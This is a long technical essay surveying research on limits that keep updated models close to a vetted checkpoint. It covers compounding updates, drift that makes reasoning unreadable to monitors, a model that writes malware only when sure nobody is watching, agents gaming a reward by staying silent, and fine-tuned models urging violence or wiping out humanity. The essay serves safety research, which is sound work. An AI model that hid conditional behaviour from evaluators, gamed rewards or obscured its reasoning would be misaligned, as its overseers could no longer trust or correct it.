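Suppose a model's behaviour consists of many independent traits, such as how much it tells users what they want to hear, and each trait varies from reply to reply along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If an update shifts only the centres of these curves, the KL divergence between the old and new behaviour is half the square of the distance moved, so a cap of 0.01 nats allows a move of √0.02, or about 0.14 standard deviations.

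A hundred such moves in one direction add up to 14.1 standard deviations. The divergence is half the square of that, or 100 nats, which is a hundred times the sum of the hundred caps. If each move instead goes in a random direction among the many traits, most of the moves are nearly at right angles to each other, so by Pythagoras their squared lengths add. The squared distance is then about 2 and the divergence about 1 nat.

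Whether the steps share a direction makes a large difference to how often a rare event occurs. For example, the vetted checkpoint gives an answer that leans more than five standard deviations towards flattery about three times in ten million. After a hundred steps towards flattery, nearly every answer leans that far. After a hundred random steps, about 0.017% of answers would, even if all the resulting movement happened to be towards flattery, and the rate would normally be much lower.

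Real updates mix the two cases, and even a small constant part outweighs the random part if it persists for enough updates. Suppose a tenth of the length of each step points in a constant direction and the rest is random. After 100 updates, the constant part and the random part each account for about 1 nat. After 1,000, the constant part accounts for 100 nats and the random part for about 10.

Rewards supply that kind of pull. When training includes a KL penalty of strength β, the ideal update multiplies each reply's probability by e^(*r*/β) and rescales. With a moving anchor, the next update starts from the result and multiplies again. If the rewards stay the same, then after *K* updates

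$$\pi_K(y)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y)\,e^{K r(y)/\beta}.$$

A single update with a penalty of β/*K* would have produced the same result. The effective penalty therefore weakens in proportion to the number of updates, even though β stays the same.

CodeBot starts by complying with 1% of requests for malware. With β at 10 and a reward of 1 for complying, one update raises this to 1.1%. Ten updates bring it to 2.7%, fifty to 60% and a hundred to 99.6%. No update moves the model more than about 0.00125 nats from the previous version, which is an eighth of a 0.01-nat cap. The hundred steps add up to only 0.05 nats, but the final version is 4.6 nats from the vetted checkpoint. If every update were anchored to the vetted checkpoint instead, the ideal result would be the same each time, and CodeBot would stay at 1.1%.

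This assumes ideal training and constant rewards. Engineers may notice the change and alter the reward, and different groups of users may pull in different directions. A pull can also fade once the model does whatever earns the reward, but the updates can strengthen it too. Zou and Donz describe a loop in which the current model determines its attempts, those attempts determine the feedback, and the feedback changes the next model. If CodeBot gives in more often, users learn that pushing back works, and more of the next batch of data consists of successful pushback.

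A steady pull is sometimes what the company wants, as when a model moves in one direction for weeks while learning a new programming library.

Caps on how far the weights can move add up in much the same way. Zou and Donz also prove that if each update can move the weights by at most some distance, *K* updates can move them by at most *K* times that distance. They bound the later effect of one bad batch of data as well. Each later update starts from weights that the bad batch has altered, so the bound grows at every update by a factor slightly above 1, which depends on the step size and on how sensitive the update rule is to the current weights. If the factor is 1.01, the bound on the effect of the first batch is 2.7 times as large after 100 updates and about 21,000 times as large after 1,000. The real effect may be far smaller, or even helpful, but discarding the latest few updates isn't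 a reliable way to undo an early mistake.

### Rewards that ignore the reasoning

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and safety reviewers read it for signs of bad intent. Reviewers can then notice a change of goal before it affects an answer, but only if the reasoning stays readable. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, preprint, 2 October 2026) proves that a common kind of training doesn't ensure that it will.

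They define language drift as the KL divergence from human language to the model's output, averaged over prompts. The training they analyse gives a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one, regardless of the reasoning. To show that drift has no upper limit, they imagine a second model that responds to each question with the reasoning a human would be least likely to write, followed by the correct answer. They then blend more and more of this model into the original. The expected reward never falls, because the second model is always correct, so every blend is a possible next checkpoint. As its share grows, the probability of any normal reasoning approaches zero and the divergence grows without limit. Drift does have a finite limit in supervised training, where a model imitates worked examples, because the examples include the reasoning. The same construction works for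 any reward that ignores the reasoning, including one based on whether a user keeps an edit.

The proof assumes training without an anchor. A small KL budget measured from a fixed checkpoint would rule out most of these blends, because they shift nearly all the probability to reasoning the checkpoint almost never produces. With a moving anchor, training could still follow the same path in steps small enough to stay under the cap, and about 23 updates of 0.01 nats each would be enough to make the strange reasoning nearly certain.

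"Unbounded" describes the worst possible run. Sullivan and Koller say that outcome rewards allow the drift but don't cause it alone, and they cite work suggesting that reinforcement learning tends to prefer solutions close to the starting model. They hypothesize that drift appears when a model has to find new ways to solve a problem.

The experiment used three models with 1 to 1.5 billion weights and a set of school maths problems. Other models read each model's reasoning, cut off at ten different points, and tried to guess the answer it was heading for. For the Llama and Gemma models, reasoning learned from outcome rewards was harder to follow than reasoning learned from examples, even between checkpoints of similar accuracy. Qwen, which could already solve many of the problems, showed almost no difference. Llama and Gemma runs that differed only in their random seed also became harder for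 one another to read, so a sister model may be a poor monitor. But after this training, the two models that drifted solved only 23% and 12% of the problems, and a weak model's muddled reasoning is hard to follow whether or not its language has drifted. The experiment therefore gives modest support to the hypothesis.

Sullivan and Koller also prove that any limit on language drift lowers the highest reward a model can reach, and they conclude that companies can't keep reasoning readable without losing performance. The theorem is weaker than that conclusion. The best-scoring model never gives a wrong answer, while human writers sometimes do. Under the definition of drift used in the proof, a model that never makes a human mistake has drifted infinitely far, even if it reasons in plain English. Sullivan and Koller accept that the divergence in the proof can come entirely from the answers. Drift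 also grows slowly as a model's errors become rarer. If people get a question wrong 10% of the time, a model that errs once in a million tries, and otherwise writes exactly as people do when they are right, has drifted by only about 1.06 nats. Sullivan and Koller don't establish how steep the trade-off is for real tasks, and none of their experiments tests this theorem.

### Two anchors at once

A company can use both kinds of anchor. Engineers who train chatbots on human ratings with PPO already tend to do this within a single training run. PPO keeps each step close to the latest model, and a KL penalty keeps the whole run close to the starting model. A company could do the same for a deployed model by limiting each update to, say, 0.01 nats from the previous version and 0.1 nats from the vetted checkpoint. The first limit protects the service from one bad batch of data, and the second keeps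 the probability of the one-in-a-million event below 1.2% however many updates follow.

Updates that all push in the same direction reach the ceiling quickly. In the bell-curve example, three such steps put the model 0.09 nats from the vetted checkpoint, and a fourth would put it at 0.16. With random steps, the model would stay under the ceiling for about ten updates. Engineers could watch for a steady push by plotting the distance from the vetted checkpoint against the number of updates. A straight line suggests that the updates are mostly unrelated, and a curve that rises with the square of the number of updates suggests that there is a steady push. The plot can't show whether the push comes from useful learning or from users wearing down the model's refusals.

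Once the model reaches the ceiling, it can learn little that would move it further from the vetted checkpoint, and the company has to decide whether to re-anchor. To re-anchor, the company freezes the current version, runs the full safety evaluation on it, and makes it the new vetted checkpoint if it passes. A new ceiling then applies from that checkpoint. Relative to the first checkpoint, however, the anchor is moving again, in larger and less frequent steps. With a ceiling of 0.1 nats each time, the bound on total variation no longer rules anything out after five re-anchorings. From then on, safety depends on the evaluations, whose errors can accumulate in several ways.

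Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Language Models under Continual Learning via Condition-Anchored Distillation*, show how errors carry over when nobody vets the new reference. Their method teaches a model a series of tasks. Before each new task, it freezes the current model as the reference and has it answer some saved prompts from earlier tasks. The new version then learns the new task while also being trained to match the probabilities of those answers. They point out that the method can't recover what the frozen model has already lost, and that the new version's error can be as large as the frozen model's error plus the drift added in the latest stage. In one test, a model with 219 million weights learned four sets of facts in turn. Ordinary training raised the loss on the earlier sets by 2.59 on average, and their method raised it by 0.67. With the sets in reverse order,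 the figures were 2.00 and 0.51. In both orders, about a quarter of the forgetting remained after only three changes of reference.

Vetting can let errors build up even when the evaluators measure perfectly. Suppose they accept a candidate if it complies with malware requests at most half a percentage point more often than the current anchor. Each decision looks reasonable, but after ten re-anchorings compliance may have risen from 1% to 6%. Medical statisticians call the same problem biocreep, where a slightly worse drug is accepted as good enough and then becomes the standard for testing the next one. A fixed standard, such as a rule that compliance must never exceed 1.5%, prevents this because each decision no longer depends on the last.

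Chance errors are harder to avoid. If 5% of candidates contain a harmful change and the evaluation misses a fifth of those, the company accepts a harmful change at 1% of its re-anchorings. The chance that this has happened at least once is about 39% after 50 re-anchorings and 63% after 100. The anchor then makes the flaw harder to remove, because the ceiling is now measured from the flawed checkpoint and any later training that would remove the flaw counts as drift.

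A persistent gap in the tests is worse still, because the errors at each re-anchoring are no longer independent. If no test covers the one-in-a-million event, its probability can rise under a ceiling of 0.1 nats to 1.2% before the first re-anchoring, 8.7% before the second, and 24%, 44% and 66% before the next three.

One precaution is to keep the first vetted checkpoint and compare every candidate with it, even when the company expects large differences. Reviewers could then ask for an explanation of each difference, including those too gradual to stand out at any single re-anchoring, though the comparison itself wouldn't limit how far the model can change. Keeping the later anchors also lets the company roll back if it finds a flaw, but it first has to work out which re-anchoring let the flaw in. As Zou and Donz note, restoring an old version can't undo what the newer one has already done,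 such as sending a payment or disclosing a secret.

### Prompts nobody measured

The bounds so far cover only the prompts on which engineers measured the divergence. Li and colleagues bound the average change on all old prompts, much as Ariq and Shahid did for a single update. This average is at most the average change on the saved prompts plus *L* times the average distance from an old prompt to its saved representative, where *L* again limits how sharply the change can vary between similar prompts.

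With a moving anchor, both terms recur at every update. A fixed anchor keeps the first term within its limit however many updates there are, but the second can still grow. *L* depends on how unevenly the model has changed since the vetted checkpoint, and each update can make the change more uneven even while the saved prompts stay within budget. A live service also receives new kinds of requests unlike any saved prompt. So unless engineers keep adding prompts, even a fixed anchor's guarantee weakens over time for requests that the saved prompts don't cover.

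The usual direction of the KL divergence, from the updated model to its reference, leaves another gap, because old behaviour can disappear while adding little to the divergence. On a given prompt, a fixed limit of 0.01 nats from the vetted checkpoint allows the model to lose any behaviour that appeared in up to 1% of that checkpoint's replies. If the anchor moves with each update and the same limit applies each time, a security warning that appeared in half of CodeBot's replies could vanish within eleven updates. Engineers can close this gap by limiting the divergence in both directions.

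All these calculations assume the worst case, where an event uses its whole allowance. Most events will change the model much less. But a small average change on saved prompts doesn't ensure that a particular ability survives. When Li and colleagues tried their method on two Qwen models that had learned to solve maths problems, both kept giving answers in the required format. The smaller model's retention of correct answers varied from run to run, and it got worse in the larger one, which has 1.7 billion weights.

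## Proofs that a model can stay close to its reference and still do harm

A small KL budget keeps a bad event rare only if the vetted checkpoint almost never causes it. In situations unlike its training data, the checkpoint may cause the event far more often than the evaluators found, and nobody has measured how often. Cohen and colleagues prove that this can make a KL limit nearly useless when the reference model imitates trusted people.

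### References that imitate trusted people

A language model trained only to predict human text is roughly this kind of imitator. The hope is that people would almost never do some terrible thing, so the imitator and an agent close to it would almost never do it either.

Keeping an agent close to a model that imitates people doesn't guarantee that the agent stays close to the people, because the two KL divergences run in opposite directions. Training reduces the divergence from the people to the imitator, which penalizes the imitator heavily for ruling out things people do but only slightly for allowing things they don't do. Suppose a person never commits a certain act, and the imitator commits it once in a thousand tries but otherwise matches the person. The divergence from the person to the imitator is only about 0.001 nats. If an agent behaves exactly like the imitator, the divergence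 from the agent to the imitator is zero, but the divergence from the agent to the person is infinite.

The problem is worst in unfamiliar situations, where the imitator's data don't determine what a person would do. Cohen and colleagues analyse an idealised imitator called Solomonoff induction, which no real computer can run. It assigns a weight to every program that might have produced the record of human behaviour. A program of *n* bits starts with a weight proportional to 2⁻ⁿ, so shorter programs start with more weight. Each weight then rises or falls according to how well the program predicts the record.

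An imitator can predict people by averaging over many programs, with more weight on shorter ones. For any program that predicts people well, there is another that makes identical predictions until some event that has never happened before, then acts to collect as much reward as possible. If this takes Δ extra bits of code, the second program starts with at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the first, and data from before the event can't change that ratio because the two programs make the same predictions. When the event happens, the imitator therefore gives a probability of at least about 2^(−Δ) to pure reward-seeking, even if the people it imitates would never behave that way. An agent can then switch to reward-seeking with a total divergence from the imitator of about 0.69 nats per extra bit, however long it runs afterwards. If the extra code took 100 bits, the total would be at most 69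 nats, which an average limit of 0.01 nats per token allows after 6,900 tokens.

More training data barely helps. As the imitator sees more kinds of event, the simplest event it hasn't seen takes more code to describe, but Cohen and colleagues show that the amount of code needed grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep meeting new road conditions despite enormous datasets. The result is dangerous if an agent can get near-maximal reward only by escaping human control and is clever enough to see how. They consider both conditions plausible for advanced systems but prove neither.

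In 2024 they looked for the same pattern in Mixtral-8x7B, then a strong open model. They trained an agent to play a teacher talking to a student. Mixtral, without further training, wrote the student's lines and also served as the reference. The agent's reward was a sentiment classifier's score, from 0 to 1, for how positive the student's replies were. With the usual fixed penalty per token for diverging from the reference, the agent either ignored the penalty once it had found a strategy that earned high reward or never learned anything. They therefore set a hard limit of 10 or 20 nats on the total divergence over the 256-token conversation.

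The classifier gave an empty reply a neutral score of 0.5, and the agents learned to say nothing so that the student would say nothing back. Most of the 20-nat agents' divergence from the reference came in the first few exchanges, after which staying silent added almost none. They also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more replies. The 10-nat agents stayed silent only some of the time. GPT-3.5, acting as judge, rated the untrained model's teaching above the 10-nat agents' in 85% of comparisons and above the 20-nat agents' in 89%. When the conversations were longer and the budget stayed the same, silence was at least as common, which supports setting budgets per conversation rather than per token.

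A budget of 10 nats is enough for a model to always show a behaviour that its reference shows in one of 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering a student with silence. If they are right, the agent ended up further from real people than from the model that imitates them. The harm was only rudeness, though, and the experiment didn't test the claim that reward-seeking itself is simple enough for an imitator to allow, because silence was simple for other reasons.

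Their proposed remedy is to use a pessimistic imitator as the reference. It keeps a set of the most plausible models of the trusted person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. The probabilities can then add up to less than one, and the remainder is the chance that the system stops and asks a person for help. If the set includes the true model of the person, no action is more probable under the reference than it is for the person. A KL budget measured from this reference is then at least as strict as the same budget measured from the person, and anything the person would never do keeps a probability of zero. Enlarging the set makes it as likely as desired that the true model is in it, but the system then asks for help more often, though these requests still become rare over time.

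Nobody knows how to compute such an imitator. Several separately trained models might approximate it, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to endorse that where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the models cover every relevant possibility. They also accept that staying close to human behaviour could limit a system with superhuman abilities.

### Rewards with rare, enormous errors

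A KL limit can also fail when the reference is sound but the reward isn't. The training reward is *U* = *V* + *X*, where *V* is the true value of a reply and *X* is error. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical overview, points out that a reward model can be accurate on average and still mislead, because training concentrates on replies where *X* is large and positive. The reference gives no protection among replies to which it gives equal probability. *GARDO* (2025) shows that for image generators, only the training reward determines which of two equally probable outputs becomes more likely.

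In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso prove that a lot depends on how quickly large errors become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if

$$\lim_{x\to\infty}e^{tx}\,\Pr(X>x)=\infty\quad\text{for every }t>0,$$

which means that the chance of a value above *x* shrinks more slowly than any exponential. If the reward under the reference is heavy-tailed, then for any target, however high, and any KL budget, however small, some policy reaches the target within the budget. To build one, pick a very high threshold *t* and raise the chance of a reward above *t* to *c*/*t*. The average reward goes up by at least about *c*, and the divergence shrinks to zero as *t* grows.

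Suppose the chance that a reply's reward contains an error above *x* is 1/*x*³ for every *x* above 1. The reference produces an error above 100 million once in 10²⁴ replies. An update that makes such errors occur once in 100,000 replies raises the average reward by 1,500, with a KL divergence of 0.0004 nats from the reference. The other 99,999 replies are as good as before, so users gain nothing. If the chance of an error above *x* were e^(−*x*) instead, no update with a divergence of 0.0004 nats could raise the average error by more than about 0.03.

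The penalty works when the error is light-tailed and independent of true value. If both follow the same bell curve, for example, half of every gain in reward is a real improvement. Loosening the penalty then raises true value without limit, as long as true value has no ceiling. Without independence, the penalty can fail even when the errors are light-tailed. Suppose the errors average zero at every level of quality but occur only among mediocre replies. Selecting for ever higher reward then leads back to mediocre replies.

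Kwa and his co-authors examined two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion weights and one with 7 billion. The rewards looked light-tailed in most of their tests, and one test was ambiguous. They also searched for text that the larger model would overrate. Using the best example they found in 1% of replies would have moved the policy about 13 nats from its reference and raised the average reward by only about 0.02. They didn't search all possible text, and both models are now old. Other researchers had already seen true quality fall under heavy optimisation of small reward models, and Kwa's group suspects the cause is statistical dependence between the reward model's error and true quality.

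The proof applies to a service that learns from its users if its rewards can be enormous. If the reward is 1 when a user keeps an edit and 0 otherwise, a 0.01-nat update can't raise the average reward by more than about 0.07. That limit doesn't hold for rewards based on revenue or trading profit, which have no fixed maximum. Clipping these rewards removes the heavy tail, but *Catastrophic Goodhart* notes that a trading agent with clipped rewards has no incentive to avoid huge losses.

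A hard cap on KL divergence also looks less attractive here than it did for CodeBot. Under a penalty, Kwa's group expects reward and divergence to grow together, so true value can still improve. Under a cap, they think true value will probably stay near zero, because once the reward is very large, a policy loses less reward by letting quality fall than by exploiting errors less often.

A follow-up, *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026), replaces KL with the Rényi divergence, which averages a power of the probability ratio instead of its logarithm. The update described above has a KL divergence of 0.0004 nats, but its Rényi divergence of order 2 is about 32. The paper proves that a fixed limit on the Rényi divergence prevents unlimited reward inflation for a broad class of heavy tails, but this doesn't show that the policy gets better.

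### Limiting the states an agent reaches

An agent that acts over many steps can do harm through a long series of slightly unusual actions. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, describe a program that doses insulin for simulated diabetes patients. Its training reward penalizes the cost of insulin, but the true reward is the patient's health. A program that gives slightly less insulin at each step has action probabilities close to those of the reference, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range.

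One proposed remedy limits how far the agent's occupancy measure, which is how often it visits each state and takes each action there, can move from the reference's. The remedy also replaces KL with the chi-squared divergence, which is the average ratio of the updated agent's frequencies to the reference's, weighted by the updated agent's frequencies, minus one. Raising an event's probability from one in a million to 1% gives a KL divergence of 0.082 nats but a chi-squared divergence of about 100.

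The guarantee depends on *r*, the correlation between the training reward and the true reward in the states and actions the reference visits. Let Δ*R̃* and Δ*R* be the changes in training reward and true reward, and let each σ be the standard deviation of that reward under the reference. Then

$$\frac{\Delta R}{\sigma_R}\;\ge\;\frac1r\left(\frac{\Delta\tilde R}{\sigma_{\tilde R}}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

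If the training reward and the true reward have a correlation of 0.9, and the training reward rises by one standard deviation at a chi-squared divergence of 1, the true reward rises by at least 0.63 standard deviations. At a divergence of 10, the bound falls to −0.42, so the true reward may have gone down. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that almost no limit on action probabilities can give a guarantee like this in general. Their proof concerns penalties that average the divergence over steps. A KL budget summed over the agent's whole run would also limit which states the agent visits, but harmless differences could use it up over a long run.

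In the insulin simulation, the reference scored −72.6 (in thousands, higher is better) and an agent with no limit scored −599. With a KL penalty on actions, the agent scored −73.4, slightly worse than the reference. With a chi-squared limit on states and actions, it scored −47.6, close to the −43.4 of an agent trained directly on the true reward. Both limits were set to the strength that scored best, which a company would find harder to identify because it can't compute the true reward.

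For a chatbot that gives one reply, the two kinds of limit are equivalent, because the agent doesn't move through a series of states. Chi-squared and KL also gave similar results in the language-model test, scoring 16.94 and 16.81. The reference scored 16.37 and unrestricted training scored 9.16. Laidlaw and colleagues expected the difference to matter once companies trained agents over many turns or with outside tools, which is how coding assistants now work.

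### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor's quantilizer limits the probability ratio directly. According to *New paper* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where she worked, a quantilizer ranks the actions of a base distribution by expected reward and picks at random from the top 10%, for example. Each action then becomes at most ten times as likely as it was, so the expected harm is at most ten times that of the base distribution. With the top 1%, the factor is a hundred. Taylor also showed that no other strategy with the same cap on harm gets more reward.

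The quantilizer's cap on how much more likely an event can become is far stricter than a KL budget of the same size. A quantilizer that picks from the top 10% has a KL divergence of about 2.3 nats from the base distribution. It can raise the chance of a one-in-a-million event to at most one in 100,000, while a KL budget of 2.3 nats would allow about 20%.

The quantilizer's guarantee covers a single choice. If an agent makes ten separate choices, each from the top 10%, some sequences of actions can become ten billion times as likely, and MIRI reports that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. The same compounding can occur when a service quantilizes each update relative to the latest version. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, adds that the bound holds only if hidden benefits are limited. Otherwise, the base distribution may look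 acceptable only because rare, large benefits offset its rare, large harms, and a quantilizer might discard the benefits and keep the harms. Only plain imitation then keeps a bound.

Carey tested quantilizers in two simulated control tasks and a pinball video game. Agents that maximised a flawed reward exploited it in all three, and quantilizers outperformed them. But quantilizers clearly beat plain imitation only in the hopping robot task, and did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. *When to use quantilization* leaves open whether any important real task meets the conditions.

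### Goals that measured behaviour can't tell apart

All of these limits compare what two models do on some set of inputs. Suppose one CodeBot refuses every request for malware, and another refuses unless the conversation contains convincing evidence that nobody will review it. If no measured prompt contains such evidence, the two models give identical probabilities on all of them, so their measured divergence is zero and even a budget of zero nats would allow an update from one to the other. Similarly, the paired programs in the proof by Cohen and colleagues agree on the whole record and differ after an event it doesn't contain.

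An updated model's goals can also differ from its reference's without any such switch. An update that made CodeBot pursue its users' approval instead of good software might use very little of its KL budget on ordinary traffic, because either goal leads to working code for most requests. The two goals would lead to different behavior when a user wants to hear that insecure code is safe.

Ariq and Shahid's guarantee for unmeasured prompts assumes that behaviour changes smoothly between similar prompts. A hidden condition makes behaviour change sharply, so the constant in their bound would be large where the bound is needed.

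An anchor also preserves whatever behaviour the vetted checkpoint already had. Suppose the vetted CodeBot has the switch, the evaluators missed it, and CodeBot writes malware 99.9% of the time when it sees the evidence. Removing that behaviour completely would take 6.9 nats on those prompts. A budget of 0.1 nats on the same prompts would let later training reduce the malware rate only to about 96%. If the protected set leaves out those prompts, later training could remove the behaviour but may never include a prompt that triggers it.

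A more ordinary version of this problem occurs when the reference is merely weak. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), which deals with a setting where no good reference exists, observes that a strong penalty for moving away from a weak reference holds performance down, while a weak penalty lets training exploit errors in the reward. *Embedded Agency* (2019) raises the question of where a quantilizer's "trusted" distribution is supposed to come from. A deployed model's reference is a checkpoint trusted because it passed a safety evaluation, so it can be no more trustworthy than the tests in that evaluation.

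### How likely are these failures?

The results from Cohen's and Kwa's groups prove that harmful policies exist within the limit, but ordinary training may never reach them. Solomonoff induction considers every possible program, whereas a neural network changes in small steps from its starting point. *Catastrophic Goodhart* states that the outcome depends on the course of training.

Some newer evidence suggests that the course of training affects the resulting model. Resetting the reference during a run is a form of moving anchor, so in theory it should match a single run with a weaker penalty. In the experiments of *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), the training reward was about the same, as predicted, but the true reward was significantly higher with resets. Calculations that assume ideal training, including the one in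 which CodeBot's compliance climbs to 99.6%, can therefore be wrong about the quality of a real model.

KL penalties also help in practice. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) found that a policy trained on an ordinary reward model did much better with a KL penalty than without one. The penalty was no longer needed once the researchers retrained the reward model not to overrate unfamiliar replies, so fixing the reward model may be an alternative to tightening the limit.

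However, the Mixtral agents found their exploit in a fairly short experiment. A service that updates its model every few hours for a year gives the model many more chances to find one, which is a reason to expect the reassurance to weaken with time, though nobody has measured how fast.

Tighter limits help against failures that increase the model's divergence from its reference. For example, if the reference stays silent in one conversation in 22,000, a KL budget of 0.1 nats for the whole conversation keeps the updated model silent in less than about 2% of conversations. When reward errors are heavy-tailed, tightening the KL budget doesn't help, but capping rewards or limiting Rényi divergence does.

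A better-placed limit also answers part of the argument from goals. Two models with different goals do different amounts of harm only if they eventually behave differently on some input. A company could run the vetted checkpoint alongside the updated model and limit their divergence on each live request, as the decoding method of He, Hayase and colleagues does with its safe model. This would measure the divergence on every prompt. If the vetted CodeBot had no switch, an updated CodeBot that had acquired one could use it only within the divergence limit. The company would have to run two models for every reply. If the vetted checkpoint had the switch from the start, the limit would not stop the malware, because both models would write it and the divergence would stay near zero.

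## Experiments on how small a weight change can alter a model's values

Emergent misalignment is the broad bad behaviour that can follow training on narrow flawed data. Experiments on it come closest to answering whether ordinary training ever reaches the harmful models whose weights are close to a safe model's.

Jan Betley and colleagues reported the effect in 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer containing an undisclosed security hole, then asked the model about unrelated matters. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model advised people to give themselves electric shocks, proposed violent schemes for making money fast, and argued for wiping out humanity. A second model graded each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence, and an answer counted as misaligned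 if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

The rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. According to *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026), the well-known figure of 20% comes from eight questions that Betley's group picked afterwards because they showed interesting behaviour. On the 48 questions the group had registered in advance, the rate was 6%. The main control, a copy of GPT-4o trained on secure code, did not become misaligned, so the flaws in the code caused the misalignment, not fine-tuning on code as such.

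Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) extended the result to advice in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, such as health, law and car maintenance, each with a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. GPT-4o became broadly misaligned after training on wrong answers in any of the fields, and stayed aligned after training on the correct ones. When asked for ways to make money fast, one copy trained only on bad car advice began its list with robbing a bank. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones, and they are harder to filter out by eye.

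### A change of rank one

In 2025, Turner, Soligo and colleagues looked for the smallest weight change that would alter a model's values. Their smallest adapter had rank one and changed a single weight matrix.

Suppose that matrix has 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, or 25 million weights. A rank-one change to it is one column of numbers *u* multiplied by one row of numbers *v*, with a scaling factor *s*:

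$$\Delta W = s\,u\,v^{\top},\qquad \Delta W\,x = s\,(v\cdot x)\,u.$$

For any input *x*, the rank-1 change only adds a multiple of one fixed direction to the output, in proportion to how far *x* points along a second fixed direction. It takes 10,000 numbers to store, less than a millionth of the number of weights in a 14-billion-weight model. A rank-32 change is the sum of 32 rank-1 changes.

As Wang and colleagues summarise the results, the effect appeared in models with as few as 0.5 billion weights, and a model with 14 billion gave misaligned answers 40% of the time while staying coherent 99% of the time. (The 40% is the strongest result across the set-ups, not a figure for the rank-one adapter.)

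The rank-one experiments pose a difficulty for parameter anchoring, even though a low-rank update can still move the weights a long way. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) repeated the rank-one set-up with a scaling factor of 256, so the adapter's stored numbers could stay small while the weights moved considerably. A cap on the stored numbers would miss this movement, while a cap on the movement itself would register it but be a poor measure of how much it mattered.

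A cap on distance is hard to set because distance adds up the changes to all the weights and ignores how they line up. Suppose the cap allows a total distance *c* in the 5,000-by-5,000 matrix. If an update scatters random changes over all 25 million weights, the output for a given input of length one moves by about *c*/71, because the changes mostly cancel. If the update is instead a rank-one change of the same size, aligned with that input, the output moves by *c*. A company would have to set the cap for the second case, making it about seventy times tighter than the scattered changes need. Capping the rank doesn't help either, because useful skills also fit into a few directions, which is why adapters are popular.

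Limits on how much a model's outputs change work better than limits on weight changes, provided they cover the right questions. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training on risky financial advice raised Llama-3.3-70B's rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. If the true starting rate was one in a thousand, that rise corresponds to a divergence of about 2.1 nats on those questions, and a limit of 0.1 nats on the same questions would have kept the rate to around 4%.

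### Does the change come suddenly?

Turner's group also described an abrupt transition partway through training, when the adapter's direction turned sharply and the model went from aligned to misaligned. If this is typical, updates of the same size can have very different effects, and a run of harmless updates is poor evidence that the next one will be harmless.

Rao and colleagues looked for the same signature in Qwen2.5-14B. At each step, they compared the adapter's movement over the previous five steps with its movement over the next five to detect turns in its path. They found a spike around step 200 in the first round of training on bad financial advice, but it didn't recur in later rounds. Overall, such signals did not consistently accompany changes in the answers. They also suggest that the changes may look sudden partly because of the scoring, since a cut-off at 30 can make a gradual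 change look like a jump.

Schreiber and Goldstein measured alignment with an average score instead of a cut-off, and saved checkpoints during training. In one run of DeepSeek-V3.1, a model with 671 billion weights, alignment stayed level until about step 8 of 40, when the model had learned 93% of the task of writing insecure code, and then fell steeply. So at least one large model shows something like a threshold in its behaviour, though the result doesn't establish whether its weights also changed abruptly. It is not yet known whether such thresholds are common.

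### Why so little is enough

The most likely explanation is that the update only has to strengthen harmful behavior the model already picked up in pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns to predict text. That text includes villains, con men and sarcastic bad advice, and fine-tuning makes the model more likely to imitate one of them.

Wang and colleagues tested this with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations into millions of features, many of which people can interpret. They compared GPT-4o before and after training on bad data and looked for the features that had grown most active. The strongest one, which they called the "toxic persona", responded to toxic speech by morally questionable characters. Adding that feature to the original GPT-4o made it misaligned, and subtracting it from the misaligned copies suppressed their misalignment. In *Data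 Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) got similar results in four open models, where single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. When they searched a million web documents for what activates these features, they found stories about villains and domination.

A persona also explains why narrow training has broad effects. If training rewards bad car advice, the model can make that advice more probable by playing a reckless character, and that character has views on other subjects too.

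Chris Cundy of the research organisation FAR.AI proposed that small adapters might make broad misalignment worse, because an adapter with few parameters could learn "method-acting" more easily than the specific skill. Cundy (2025), in *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?*, trained adapters of 18 different ranks, from 2 to 512, and found that misalignment peaked at a rank of about 50. Support for the hypothesis is weak so far, because the peak rate was only about 2%, two questions accounted for most of it, and some misalignment remained at the highest ranks, where the hypothesis predicts very little.

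### Ordinary data

Harmless data can also weaken safety. For a deployed service, this matters more than the effect of training on deliberately bad answers, because most live feedback is not deliberately bad.

*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, Findings of ACL 2026, a computational linguistics conference) examined which harmless examples weaken a model's safety training. The researchers computed each example's gradient, which gives the direction and strength of its push on the weights. They then fine-tuned two models on 3,000 examples from Dolly, a public set of 15,000 ordinary instructions and answers, choosing examples with the largest gradients, with mid-sized gradients, or at random. They measured how often the fine-tuned models complied with harmful requests, and how much of the original safety margin remained when the weights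 were shifted slightly in random directions.

| Model and examples used | Safety margin kept | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B, before training | 100% | 2.1% |
| Strongest pull | 62% | 18.4% |
| Random | 73% | 12.7% |
| Middling pull | 83% | 5.8% |
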